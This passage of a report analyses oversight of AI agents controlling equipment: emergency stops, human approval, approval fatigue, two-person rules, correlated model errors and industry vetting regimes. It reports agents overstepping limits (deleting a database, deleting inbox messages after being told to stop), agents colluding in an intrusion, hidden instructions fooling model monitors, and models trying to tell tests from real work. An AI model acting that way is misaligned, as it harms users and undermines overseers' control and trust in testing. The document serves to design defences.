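Removing a valve's connection means someone has to walk to it every time it has to move, and in an emergency that may take too long or put them in danger. Removing the connection makes most sense for operations that are rare, slow and very harmful if they happen at the wrong time. For a valve that needs adjusting every few minutes, a bounded set-point with an independent interlock will usually be more practical.

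### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop is supposed to put equipment into a safe state quickly. For a saw or a conveyor belt, this usually means cutting the power, but many other machines need power to remain safe. An F-16 needs its engine running to climb. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens uses fans to keep air flowing inwards, and stopping them weakens the containment. A nuclear reactor still produces around 6% of its full heat just after shutdown, so it still needs cooling. A weapon that has left its launcher may have no emergency stop.

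SafeGate halts the robot as soon as it detects a violation and then blocks every further action. This is sensible if the robot is standing on the floor empty-handed. But if it is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's lap, the safest next step may be to move the pan away, which SafeGate would block.

One stop can also lead to another. Records from the plant in South Korea show a cascade of stops at low airflow that began with a humidity sensor stuck at zero.

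An agent's permission to stop equipment is a form of privileged access, even though it may seem harmless. An attacker who gains control of the agent could use that permission to shut down a ventilation system.

Stopping the agent also does not necessarily stop the machine. If an operator ends the agent's program while a heater is on, the heater stays on. The operator needs a fallback designed in advance for that equipment. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a fault-handling design for process plants in which software checks each proposed recovery against interlocks and operating limits, and switches to a safe fallback if it finds no acceptable plan. In Joo and Kim's tests, the fallback was to restore the original set-point at the end of every run, including runs that ended early, and to read the value back to confirm it. This works for an air-drying plant because its original setting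 is known to be safe and remains so for hours. Once a chemical reaction is under way, the original setting may no longer be safe, and the fallback might have to add coolant or empty the vessel.

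## Human approval and the two-person rule

Some harmful requests satisfy every fixed rule. Paying a false invoice can fall within an agent's permissions, and an order for dangerous DNA can name the approved supplier and stay under the spending cap. Organisations usually have a person decide such cases. This can work when the person gets a few requests a day and has time to study them, but users of current agents often get far more and approve nearly all of them.

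### Three arrangements

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for three arrangements that give very different protection.

1. A person approves each action, and nothing takes effect until they do.
2. A person watches the agent work, and each action takes effect unless they stop it.
3. A person reviews the agent's actions afterwards, when they have already taken effect.

The difference is clearest when nobody is paying attention. Suppose the biologist's agent decides at 3 a.m., while she is asleep, to raise chamber four from 37 to 42 degrees. If she has to approve each action, the chamber stays at 37 at least until she wakes. If she is supposed to watch and object when necessary, the chamber warms because she didn't object. If she only reviews actions afterwards, the chamber warms even if she is awake, and she learns about it from the log.

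Watching an agent works only if the person can notice a mistake and act before it causes harm. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database in nine seconds. Reviewing afterwards is enough for reversible actions, and it can also give the organisation a reason to narrow the agent's permissions.

Many users mix these arrangements. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. About 69% said they interrupt or redirect an agent as it works, and 52% said they check the result afterwards.

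Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, found that users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

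Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but few of the interruptions seem to have been about danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They also supervised harder work less. On the interface other companies use to access Claude, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

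### What makes approval real

Clicking "allow" is a decision only if the reviewer has enough time and information and can refuse without penalty.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied something close to the first condition in *Looks Fine to Me*, where 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants missed 43 of the 71 flaws. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the flaw and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the flaw, so the study doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more. But a reviewer with one minute per request can't check as thoroughly as one with ten.

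Approval prompts often show a command but not its effect, so the user lacks the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

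Sometimes a reviewer can't judge an action from even a full description of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie in earlier steps of the task. For example, a scientist approving a DNA order needs to know whether the agent designed the sequence itself earlier. Showing the reviewer every step doesn't solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes user studies in which people with a detailed record of an agent's steps still missed small errors with large effects.

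The power to refuse an agent's actions has to come from software outside the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. A policy enforcement point could have held each deletion until she approved it.

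A reviewer may also want to change an action instead of approving or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's agent service that hands the action back to a person, who can edit its details before it runs.

The last condition depends on the employer. If a technician's refusal halts a production line and she has to justify it to her manager, she will probably refuse less often than she should. Even if she doesn't have to justify a refusal, checking and refusing take time. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a fast agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Participants in the experiments on approval lost nothing by refusing, so the experiments can't show how much a penalty matters.

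### How carefully people approve

Automation bias and approval fatigue both make human approval unreliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and approval fatigue is the loss of attention as requests pile up. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may not reduce automation bias.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That would be the right rate if 97% of the commands were safe, so a better test is whether people refuse a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

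The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing at stake, so an engineer at a power station would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which lets its agent run for longer. Still, the drop in the share of commands caught, from 17% to 5%, is what approval fatigue would produce, but fatigue can't explain why testers who had just started missed five commands in six.

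In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. For another group, a model approved eight safe actions and referred the other ten to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the seven. Cutting the number of requests by nearly half didn't improve their decisions, although 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

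A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the day began, and blocked only about 40%. Although they could have banned whole categories of action, such as spending money, 114 of their 140 rules required the agent to ask first. When the agent asked about one of the seven actions, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Some of these approvals were harmless. Among the people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it read private messages.

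Reviewers are also poor judges of their own attention. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed a flaw in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. A visible failure made them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws in the task straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that occasional visible failures won't keep a reviewer alert all day.

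About 48% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they read permission requests carefully. About 21% approve by default, and 34% say they have become less careful over time. Since people overrate how careful they are, the true figures are probably worse.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They apply an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. Dissanayake and colleagues offer some indirect support, finding that advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden flaws and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If finding flaws depends on programming skill, and people lose that skill by delegating their programming, their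 reviews will get worse.

### Twenty requests a day or four hundred

Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are harmful and that one reviewer works eight hours a day, 250 days a year. At 20 requests a day, she has 24 minutes to review each request and sees 50 harmful ones a year. At 400 requests a day, she has 72 seconds to review each request and sees 1,000 harmful ones a year.

How many she misses depends on how attentive she is. A careless reviewer might match Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of harmful requests among her first 50 of the day and 5% after that. For a careful reviewer, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, provides a simple model of fatigue. The chance that she judges the ℓth request of the day correctly is

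*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of requests she can handle before she tires. With *C* set to 50, she makes no mistakes in the first 50 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request until she catches only 20%.

At 400 requests a day, the careless reviewer sees an average of 0.5 harmful requests among her first 50 and 3.5 among the rest. She catches 17% of the first group and 5% of the second, or 0.26 a day in total. She misses the other 3.74, which adds up to 935 a year. The careful reviewer misses an average of 66% of harmful requests over the day, or 661 a year.

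| Requests the reviewer sees | Harmful requests a year | Missed, careless reviewer | Missed, careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 50 | 42 | 0 |
| 400 a day | 1,000 | 935 | 661 |
| The riskiest 20 of 400 a day | 1,000 | 847 | 100 |

In the last row, software approves 380 requests a day and sends the reviewer the 20 that look riskiest. It catches 90% of the harmful requests and approves the rest, which amount to 100 a year. This cuts the careful reviewer's misses by 85% but the careless reviewer's by only 9%. Sending a reviewer fewer requests therefore helps a lot, but only if she uses the extra time to check them.

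Turan finds a similar result in a simulation of 125 example actions. With the same reviewer capacity of 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 22% when the reviewer was sent 72% of all actions. The result follows from the fatigue formula, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people. The formula is also generous, because even fresh reviewers make mistakes.

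### The dispute over every step

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about whether a person can stay involved at every step of an AI agent's work. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, reported the discussion. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep this up, given cutbacks and limited support from contractors. He would give agents restricted privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back to staff. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that the human "has always to be in the loop" and that his agency was taking this approach.

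The two may be closer than they sound, since a person who watches an agent and can stop it is also in the loop. If Phogat meant that a person should approve every action, the numbers are evidence against his position, because someone who clicks through 400 requests a day is involved at every step but misses most of the harmful ones. Bainbridge's irony partly supports his position, though, because staff who only read an agent's reports will lose the practice they need to step in.

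Rojas's proposal has the opposite weakness, because a report comes too late if the agency can't reverse the action. This suggests keeping approval for actions that nobody can undo. There may be few of these. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls on its interface are irreversible, or about three in 400, and a reviewer could give each of those more than two hours. However, Anthropic used Claude to make the estimate. Nearly half of the calls also came from software engineering, where backups are common, so the share is likely to be higher in a chemical plant.

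People also seem to engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about preference rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. A laboratory could similarly approve a whole campaign of experiments at once.

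### The two-person rule

One approver may not be enough for an operation that could kill many people, because that person could be mistaken, malicious or under threat. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part, so neither can carry out the operation alone.

The best-known use of the two-person rule is with nuclear weapons. The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step, so a guard without that knowledge doesn't count. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers have to operate the launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to work them all.

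The two-person rule protects against one person's error, breakdown or treachery, and it means a blackmailer must coerce two people. It doesn't stop two people who conspire or who both believe a false order. It also doesn't determine who may give the order. In the United States, the president can give it alone.

A two-person rule adds little protection when both people make the same assumption. In August 2007, Air Force crews at Minot in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, thinking the missiles carried no warheads, and the bomber flew them to Louisiana. Several people along the way should have checked the missiles, but nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

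A pathogen laboratory could require two scientists to approve any command that opens a particular freezer. If each misses 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both will miss 1%. Two reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would both miss about 75%, so adding a second reviewer does little to correct for careless review. The approval system should hide the first scientist's answer until the second has given hers. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and a colleague's decision may well have the same effect.

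One scientist and her own agent don't satisfy the two-person rule, because an agent that follows her instructions will help her steal a sample if she wants to.

### A second model as the second person

A laboratory might use another AI model as the second approver to save a salary. Models also don't get tired. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. But two models can both fail for the same reason, as two interlocks can when they share a sensor.

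Suppose that a model misses 10% of harmful requests, and that the laboratory blocks a request if any copy of the model objects. Let *b* be the share of harmful requests that every copy misses because of a blind spot in the model, and let each copy miss the others independently with probability *q*. The share that gets past *n* copies is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*^*n*.

The table shows how many of 10,000 harmful requests get through, with *q* chosen so that a single copy always misses 1,000.

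| Share that every copy misses (*b*) | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 182 | 107 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 804 | 800 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With no blind spots, the second copy removes 90% of the remaining failures. If blind spots account for eight of the ten percentage points, the second copy removes 20% and a third removes almost none of the rest. Copies of one model that receive the same text are probably near the bottom of the table, because they share the same training and a hidden instruction that fools one will usually fool the others. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to have several agents agree before a high-stakes action adds little protection if the agents are copies.

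Using a different company's model helps, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models often give the same wrong answers, especially when both models are accurate overall. A model from Google and one from Writer, another developer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

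*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests whether a group of models can correct its members' mistakes. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Under a two-person rule, though, either person can block an action, so the more relevant figure is how often all the models are wrong together. This happened on 1.6% of the questions. That is much better than the best model's 9.5%, but if each model were wrong 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong together only about three times in 100 billion. Giving 15 models a veto would also block many harmless requests, because any one of them could reject a request by mistake.

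The second model can be more independent if it sees different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automatic check sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the material its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for an action's approval, and a hidden instruction on a web page never reaches the check. An early version still missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic warns that it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

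Two models that can communicate may conspire, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face intrusion. A model that serves as the second approver should have no channel to the agent it checks except the request.

Pairing a model with a person would have helped very little in Anthropic's study, although such a pair should work better because the two tend to fail for different reasons. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Blocking every command that either one objected to would have lowered the share that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. The main reason was that the testers caught so few dangerous commands. Shared errors had a smaller effect, since both would have missed about 100 commands if they had failed independently, compared with the 110 they actually missed. A reviewer who refused 90% of the commands the check missed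 would have lowered the share to about 1%.

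## How high-risk industries control privileged access

A two-person rule depends on the reliability of both people, so organisations that handle reactors, warheads and dangerous pathogens screen their staff carefully. Staff have to pass background checks and sometimes psychological tests, and colleagues often have a duty to report odd behaviour. Little of that has an obvious equivalent for software. The US stock market regulator took a different approach to trading programs, which can place thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. It required brokers to impose hard limits on the programs' orders, rather than trying to judge whether the programs were reliable.

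### Nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires power companies to vet anyone allowed to enter the protected parts of a nuclear plant unescorted. NRC's *Access Authorization* describes how the commission tightened these controls after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The current rule, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), also requires vetting for anyone who can affect a plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness "by electronic means", on site or remotely. A network administrator with this kind of access therefore goes through much the same process as a reactor operator, even when working from home.

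The company confirms the applicant's identity with a Social Security number and fingerprints. It questions employers from the past three years, reads the full credit and criminal history, and calls references who are not relatives. Every applicant takes a standard psychological test, and candidates for critical jobs, including reactor operators and plant network administrators, also have a clinical interview.

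A separate programme covers drugs and alcohol. The eCFR's *Drug and alcohol testing* requires plants to test people before granting access, when their behaviour gives cause, after certain accidents that involve human error, and at random. The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of people in the programme. Anyone tested goes straight back into the draw, so at the minimum rate a worker has only about a 39% chance (1 − *e*^−0.5) of being randomly tested in any year. The random tests still deter drug and alcohol use because workers can't predict when they will be tested.

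Approval lapses unless the company keeps renewing it. Colleagues watch for worrying behaviour, supervisors review each person every year, and the company repeats the credit and criminal checks every five years, or every three for critical jobs. A manager keeps a list of the people who still need to enter each vital area, where the most safety-critical equipment is, and has to re-approve the list at least every 31 days.

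Plants can withdraw access quickly. Staff must promptly report their own arrests, and an official has to reconsider their access on the day the report arrives. If a colleague's report makes the official doubt someone, that person loses access during the investigation. If one plant has turned a person down, no other plant can admit them, even with an escort, until they have passed the full initial process.

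### Nuclear weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022) sorts jobs by their holders' access to nuclear weapons and technical knowledge of them. A technician who has access to a weapon and knows how to damage or launch it holds a "critical" position. A crane operator who moves weapons but lacks technical knowledge holds a "controlled" one, and a cook with no access needs no certification. Critical positions normally require eligibility for Top Secret information, and controlled positions require eligibility for Secret.

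The military's categories would be awkward to apply to AI agents. A general-purpose model has absorbed a great deal of technical material, whatever job its owner gives it, so there is no equivalent of the crane operator. The owner would have to treat almost any access as critical.

Before certifying someone, an official interviews them and reads their medical and personnel files and the results of a security investigation. The investigation happens again every five years. In between, certified staff take drug tests and must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. The military keeps as few of these positions as possible and reviews them annually.

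The commander alone is responsible for judging fitness. The certifying official can suspend a person immediately, for up to three months at first and a year in total, without first deciding to remove them permanently. Under the manual, people whose investigation is still under way may work under interim certification, but two of them may not form a two-person team.

### Dangerous pathogens

US regulations call the most dangerous pathogens and toxins "select agents". Under the eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, everyone needs approval from the health or agriculture department before they can have access to one. Approval follows a security check by the Attorney General and lasts at most three years.

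The definition of access covers anyone who possesses the material or has "the ability to gain possession" of it, so a technician with a key to the freezer has access even if she never opens it. Software that can unlock the freezer and send a robot arm into it also has access to the pathogen by this test, which resembles effective authority.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* lists the people whom the law bars from access, including anyone convicted of or indicted for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. If a laboratory finds that a staff member now falls into one of these categories, it must remove their access immediately and notify the government.

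The government places the pathogens with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm in a category called Tier 1. Because a criminal record check reveals little about someone who has never committed a crime, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (Federal Register, 2012) added a suitability assessment before access to these pathogens and monitoring afterwards. The monitoring relies heavily on staff reporting concerns about themselves and each other.

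Laboratories must also control access to rooms and computers. The security rules in the eCFR require an approved person to stay with any cleaner or repair worker who might otherwise reach the material. Staff may not share keycards or passwords. The laboratory records the name of everyone who enters, the name of any escort, and the date and time, and keeps those records for three years. Tier 1 material must be behind at least three physical barriers, and a security force or the police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm unless the barriers can hold an intruder for longer.

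### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, and a federal regulator approves them. NERC's *CIP-004-7* requires grid companies to confirm the identity of anyone with electronic or unescorted physical access to their more important control systems, and to check seven years of that person's criminal records. Companies must repeat the check every seven years. Reactor operators face a much heavier examination.

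The standard is stricter about keeping permissions accurate. Each quarter, the company must verify that everyone with access has an authorisation record. At least every 15 months, it must check that each account has only the privileges it needs. When someone leaves, the company must revoke their remote access and their right to enter unescorted within 24 hours.

A companion standard, CIP-005, governs how users connect. Remote users must reach a control system through an intermediate computer, over an encrypted link, with at least two forms of proof of identity. The company must also be able to see which suppliers are connected and to disconnect them.

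In March 2026, FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator, approved new versions of these standards to cover virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs many simulated ones. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), they take effect in 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that the personnel checks will then extend to people who administer the shared machines. The reason is that whoever controls a shared machine can control everything running on it. The same reasoning applies to anyone who can change an AI agent's model or instructions.

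### Trading software and the Knight Capital loss

Before 2011, some US brokers let customers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's identifier, bypassing the broker's checks. The exchange accepted the orders because they carried a trusted identifier, much as a database accepts a query from an AI agent using a borrowed account. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010.

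The rule requires a broker to check orders before they reach the market. Its systems must reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

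With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund can write any trading program it likes, but it can't change the limit the broker places on that program.

On 1 August 2012, a year after the rule took effect, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, sent a stream of unintended orders that its limit didn't stop because the limit wasn't connected to its order system. According to the SEC's 2013 order, an employee had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders, but not on the eighth. The new software reused a setting that, on the old server, switched on a function Knight had abandoned years earlier. That function kept sending orders because it couldn't detect that they had already been filled.

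In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The firm was left with about $6.65 billion of shares it had bought or sold by mistake, and lost over $460 million getting out of them. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

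The stray trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit existed only in a monitoring tool that people were supposed to watch, and nothing in the order path enforced it. The position grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

No one had attacked Knight, and its software had permission for everything it did. Vetting the programmer would not have helped. An automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router almost immediately, even if no one understood what had gone wrong.

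For this reason the trading rule is a closer precedent for AI agents than the regimes that vet people. It limits what software can do, and the limits are applied before an order takes effect and at the speed of the software. A utility could do the same by putting its agent's limits in a gateway or controller that the agent cannot change, with interlocks as a backup.

The comparison has weaknesses. A broker can express most of its limits in dollars, whereas no simple number measures how dangerous a DNA sequence is. Financial losses are also easier to recover from than deaths. And Knight was trading through its own systems, so the firm that ran the faulty program was also responsible for the limit. A power company that builds both its agent and the gateway would face the same temptation to postpone the connection.

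### What carries over to agents

The table compares the main elements of the five regimes. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for an AI agent, which few organisations have in full.

| Element | Nuclear plants | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Grid | Trading software | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Social Security number, fingerprints | Security clearance record | Government approves each person | Employer confirms identity | Approved people and accounts | Own key, which copies may share |
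| Vetting | Background, credit, psychology, drug tests | Clearance, medical files, interview, drug tests | Federal check, plus suitability for Tier 1 | Seven years of criminal records | None for the program | Tests of each version |
| Need for access | List re-approved every 31 days | Fewest possible posts, reviewed yearly | Computer access by role | Privileges checked every 15 months | Credit limit per customer | Permissions per task |
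| Escort | For visitors | Certified staff only in designated posts | Continuous, by an approved person | For visitors | Automatic check of each order | Gateway check of each call |
| Separation of duties | Independent auditors | Two-person teams | Government approves, laboratory monitors | Little in these two standards | Broker controls the limits | Limits outside the agent's control |
| Logging | Access decisions | Certifications and removals | Every entry, with name and time | Access authorisations | Immediate trade reports | Every call, with version and user |
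| Revocation | Review on the day of a reported arrest | Suspension before a final decision | Immediate if the law excludes the person | Within 24 hours of leaving | Order blocked at the limit | At the next request |

Logging is easy to apply to agents and may work better for them than for people. A laboratory's entry log shows that a scientist was in the room but not what she did there, while a gateway can record every command an agent sends. Identifying the agent is harder, because a laboratory that runs twelve copies of an agent needs to know which copy acted, which version of the model it was running, and who it was acting for.

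The rules for revoking access also apply to AI agents, but the deadlines have to be shorter. Twenty-four hours is reasonable for an engineer who has just handed in her laptop, but an agent that sends a request every five seconds would send 17,280 in that time. The operator also has to withdraw access from every copy and sub-agent at once, or the remaining ones will continue the task.

In the human regimes, events such as an arrest or a resignation prompt a review of someone's access. An agent will not be arrested or resign, so its operator has to choose other triggers, such as a failed test, a run of refused requests, or any sign that the agent has read hidden instructions.

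Time-limited access can be applied to AI agents almost unchanged. The nuclear industry's 31-day access list and an agent's one-hour token both require confirmation that access is still needed, and software can provide it far more often than a manager can.

Escorts are harder to replace. A scientist accompanying a repair worker can keep up with him and tell whether he has a reason to open the freezer. A gateway can keep up with an agent, but it checks each request against fixed rules, so it may allow one that makes no sense.

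### How well vetting works on people

Nobody really knows how well vetting people prevents insider sabotage, because such sabotage is so rare that a plant with excellent checks and a plant with poor ones will probably both go decades without a case.

The best-known insider case is the anthrax attack of autumn 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher who had worked at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, for about two decades and had helped investigators analyse the spores. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

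If the FBI was right, barriers against outsiders would not have stopped Ivins, because he was authorised to be in the laboratory. He would probably also have passed the federal security check that Congress introduced in 2002, since he had no criminal record. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later read his medical files and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance. That supports the suitability assessments that laboratories now carry out for Tier 1 pathogens. But the panel already knew that the FBI had accused him, and warning signs are much easier to find when the suspect is known.

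Even a good vetting test will mostly flag innocent people, because saboteurs are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of 10,000 staff will turn to sabotage, and that the test flags 90% of saboteurs and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 100 innocent people and have a one in ten chance of missing the saboteur. The regimes therefore need other defences for when vetting fails.

Reporting by colleagues works poorly when they share the fault they are supposed to report. In January 2014 the Air Force suspended 92 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, about half the base's total, for sharing answers on proficiency tests or knowing that others had. All of them had a duty to report under the reliability programme, but investigators discovered the cheating only because they were looking into drug use. AI agents that supervise copies of themselves would have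 the same weakness.

The evidence for the less personal controls is also mixed, but it's easier to learn from. In 2019 a US grid company agreed to pay a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of NERC's security standards, which suggests that even well-resourced firms struggle to keep access records and settings in order. Trading limits have also partly failed. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London, under British rules similar to the SEC's, meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's hard limits blocked more than half of it, but the rest triggered only a warning, which the trader clicked past. About $1.4 billion of shares had been sold by the time he cancelled.

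### Approving an agent instead of a person

Vetting assumes that a person will be much the same next year, so her record is evidence of how she will behave. She could also lose her career and her liberty if she misused her access. A nuclear plant can therefore wait five years before repeating a credit check.

None of this is true of an AI agent. Its supplier can replace the model overnight under the same name, and the new one may behave differently. Text on a web page can redirect it halfway through a task. Every copy shares the same faults. Operators can't rely on the threat of dismissal or prison to deter it.

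Yet agents have a major advantage over people as subjects of vetting, because an operator can test them directly. Given enough computing time, an operator can put an agent through 10,000 simulated emergencies, leave a stray password in each and count how often the agent takes it. No plant can do this with a job applicant. Agents also fail often enough for such tests to measure how often they do, whereas no interview can measure a one in 10,000 chance of sabotage.

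Operators still need to run many tests. If an agent completes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one task in 10,000 goes badly wrong, an operator therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a year would take 30 years to complete that many. If the supplier updates the model every two months and the operator repeats the tests after each update, the operator needs 180,000 tests a year, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real turbine.

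Even 30,000 tests without a failure would not show how the agent would respond to new hidden instructions that an attacker designs afterwards. The results might also mislead if the model can tell a test from real work, as some of Anthropic's models tried to do in 2026. An operator can adapt the nuclear industry's random testing by mixing occasional test cases into the agent's normal workload, with the dangerous commands disconnected.

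Approval of an AI agent should cover a specific combination of model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and end when any of them changes. Pathogen laboratories already follow a similar rule. The government's authorisation to transfer a pathogen lasts 30 days, but under the eCFR it becomes void immediately if any of the facts behind it change.

Repeating every test after every small edit would be wasteful, and the nuclear rule offers a compromise. Someone returning to a plant after less than a month away needs only a few basic checks. After more than a year, they need a new psychological assessment, and after three years they start again from the beginning. An operator could similarly run a short set of tests after a change in wording, add tests of tool combinations when the agent gets a new tool, and repeat everything for a new model. This works only if the supplier lets the operator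 keep an unchanged version of the agent, and that version may have a weakness that the update was meant to repair.

The remaining substitute for vetting is to make a named person answerable for the agent. Each registered pathogen laboratory has a Responsible Official, whom the government vets and who must be physically present at the laboratory, not just available by telephone or video. If the official leaves, the laboratory must tell the government immediately and may keep its pathogens only if it appoints an approved replacement. An agent's access could likewise depend on its responsible person and lapse when that person leaves. The role is worth having only if its holder can suspend the agent without asking permission and has time to read its logs, because otherwise the role only settles who will be blamed if something goes wrong.

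A dishonest employee with no access to the turbine could also do a great deal of damage by editing the instructions of an agent that controls it. Traditional vetting is therefore still useful for the people who can change the agent. The nuclear industry already vets the officials who grant access and the contractors who carry out background checks. Since 2017, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has required the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm to register and pass an exam. For an agent that runs on a developer's servers, the equivalent group would include some of the developer's own staff. A nuclear plant that relies on a contractor's vetting must have the right to audit the contractor without notice, and a power company may find it hard to get an AI developer to agree to the same term.

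## Agents in laboratories

Some laboratories already let AI agents choose experiments that robots or instruments run overnight with nobody present. But people still do much of the handling, so strict limits on agents would change today's laboratories less than one might expect. The limits would matter most where an agent works for a distant customer, orders DNA, or has access to material that could start an outbreak.

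### What agents do there now

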